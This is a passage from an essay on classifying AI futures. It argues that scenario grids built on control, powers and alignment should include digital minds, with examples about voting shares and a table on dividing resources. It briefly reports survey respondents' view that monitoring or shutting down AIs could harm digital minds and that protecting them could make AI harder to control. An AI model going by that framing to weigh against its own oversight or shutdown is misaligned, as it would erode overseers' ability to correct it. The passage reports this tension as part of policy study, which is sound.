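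The practical objection, that extra variables make a grid too large, is harder to answer. Seven more yes/no variables would expand the eight-cell grid of control, powers and alignment to 1,024 cells. Authors can limit this growth by asking the new question only about worlds that would otherwise count as good, as in a tree, or by leaving a variable out and saying so.

Leaving digital minds out of a typology does harm when it hides a reason to choose differently. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey noted that monitoring AIs and shutting them down could harm digital minds, and that protecting those minds could make AI harder to control. Voting raises a similar conflict. If ten billion people shared a democracy with a trillion digital minds, and each had one vote, people would have about 1% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that those who copy themselves might have to share their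 vote with the copies. An official using a typology without digital minds would not see the need for such a rule until it was too late to adopt one.

The clearest case concerns how to divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies, on the assumption that digital minds would make the world enormously richer:

| Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | From an ordinary human perspective | If everyone's welfare counts equally |
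|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Best | Far below the best |
| 0% | 100% | Disastrous | Best |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or more | About 99.99% as good as the best |

A scheme based only on outcomes for people would put the first and third policies in the same cell, and anyone using it to choose between them would choose the first. Someone who thinks that digital minds might matter has a strong reason to choose the third, because it would leave people only slightly worse off and could benefit those minds immensely. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hard part to be making such a division last, because whichever side became stronger could later take the rest.
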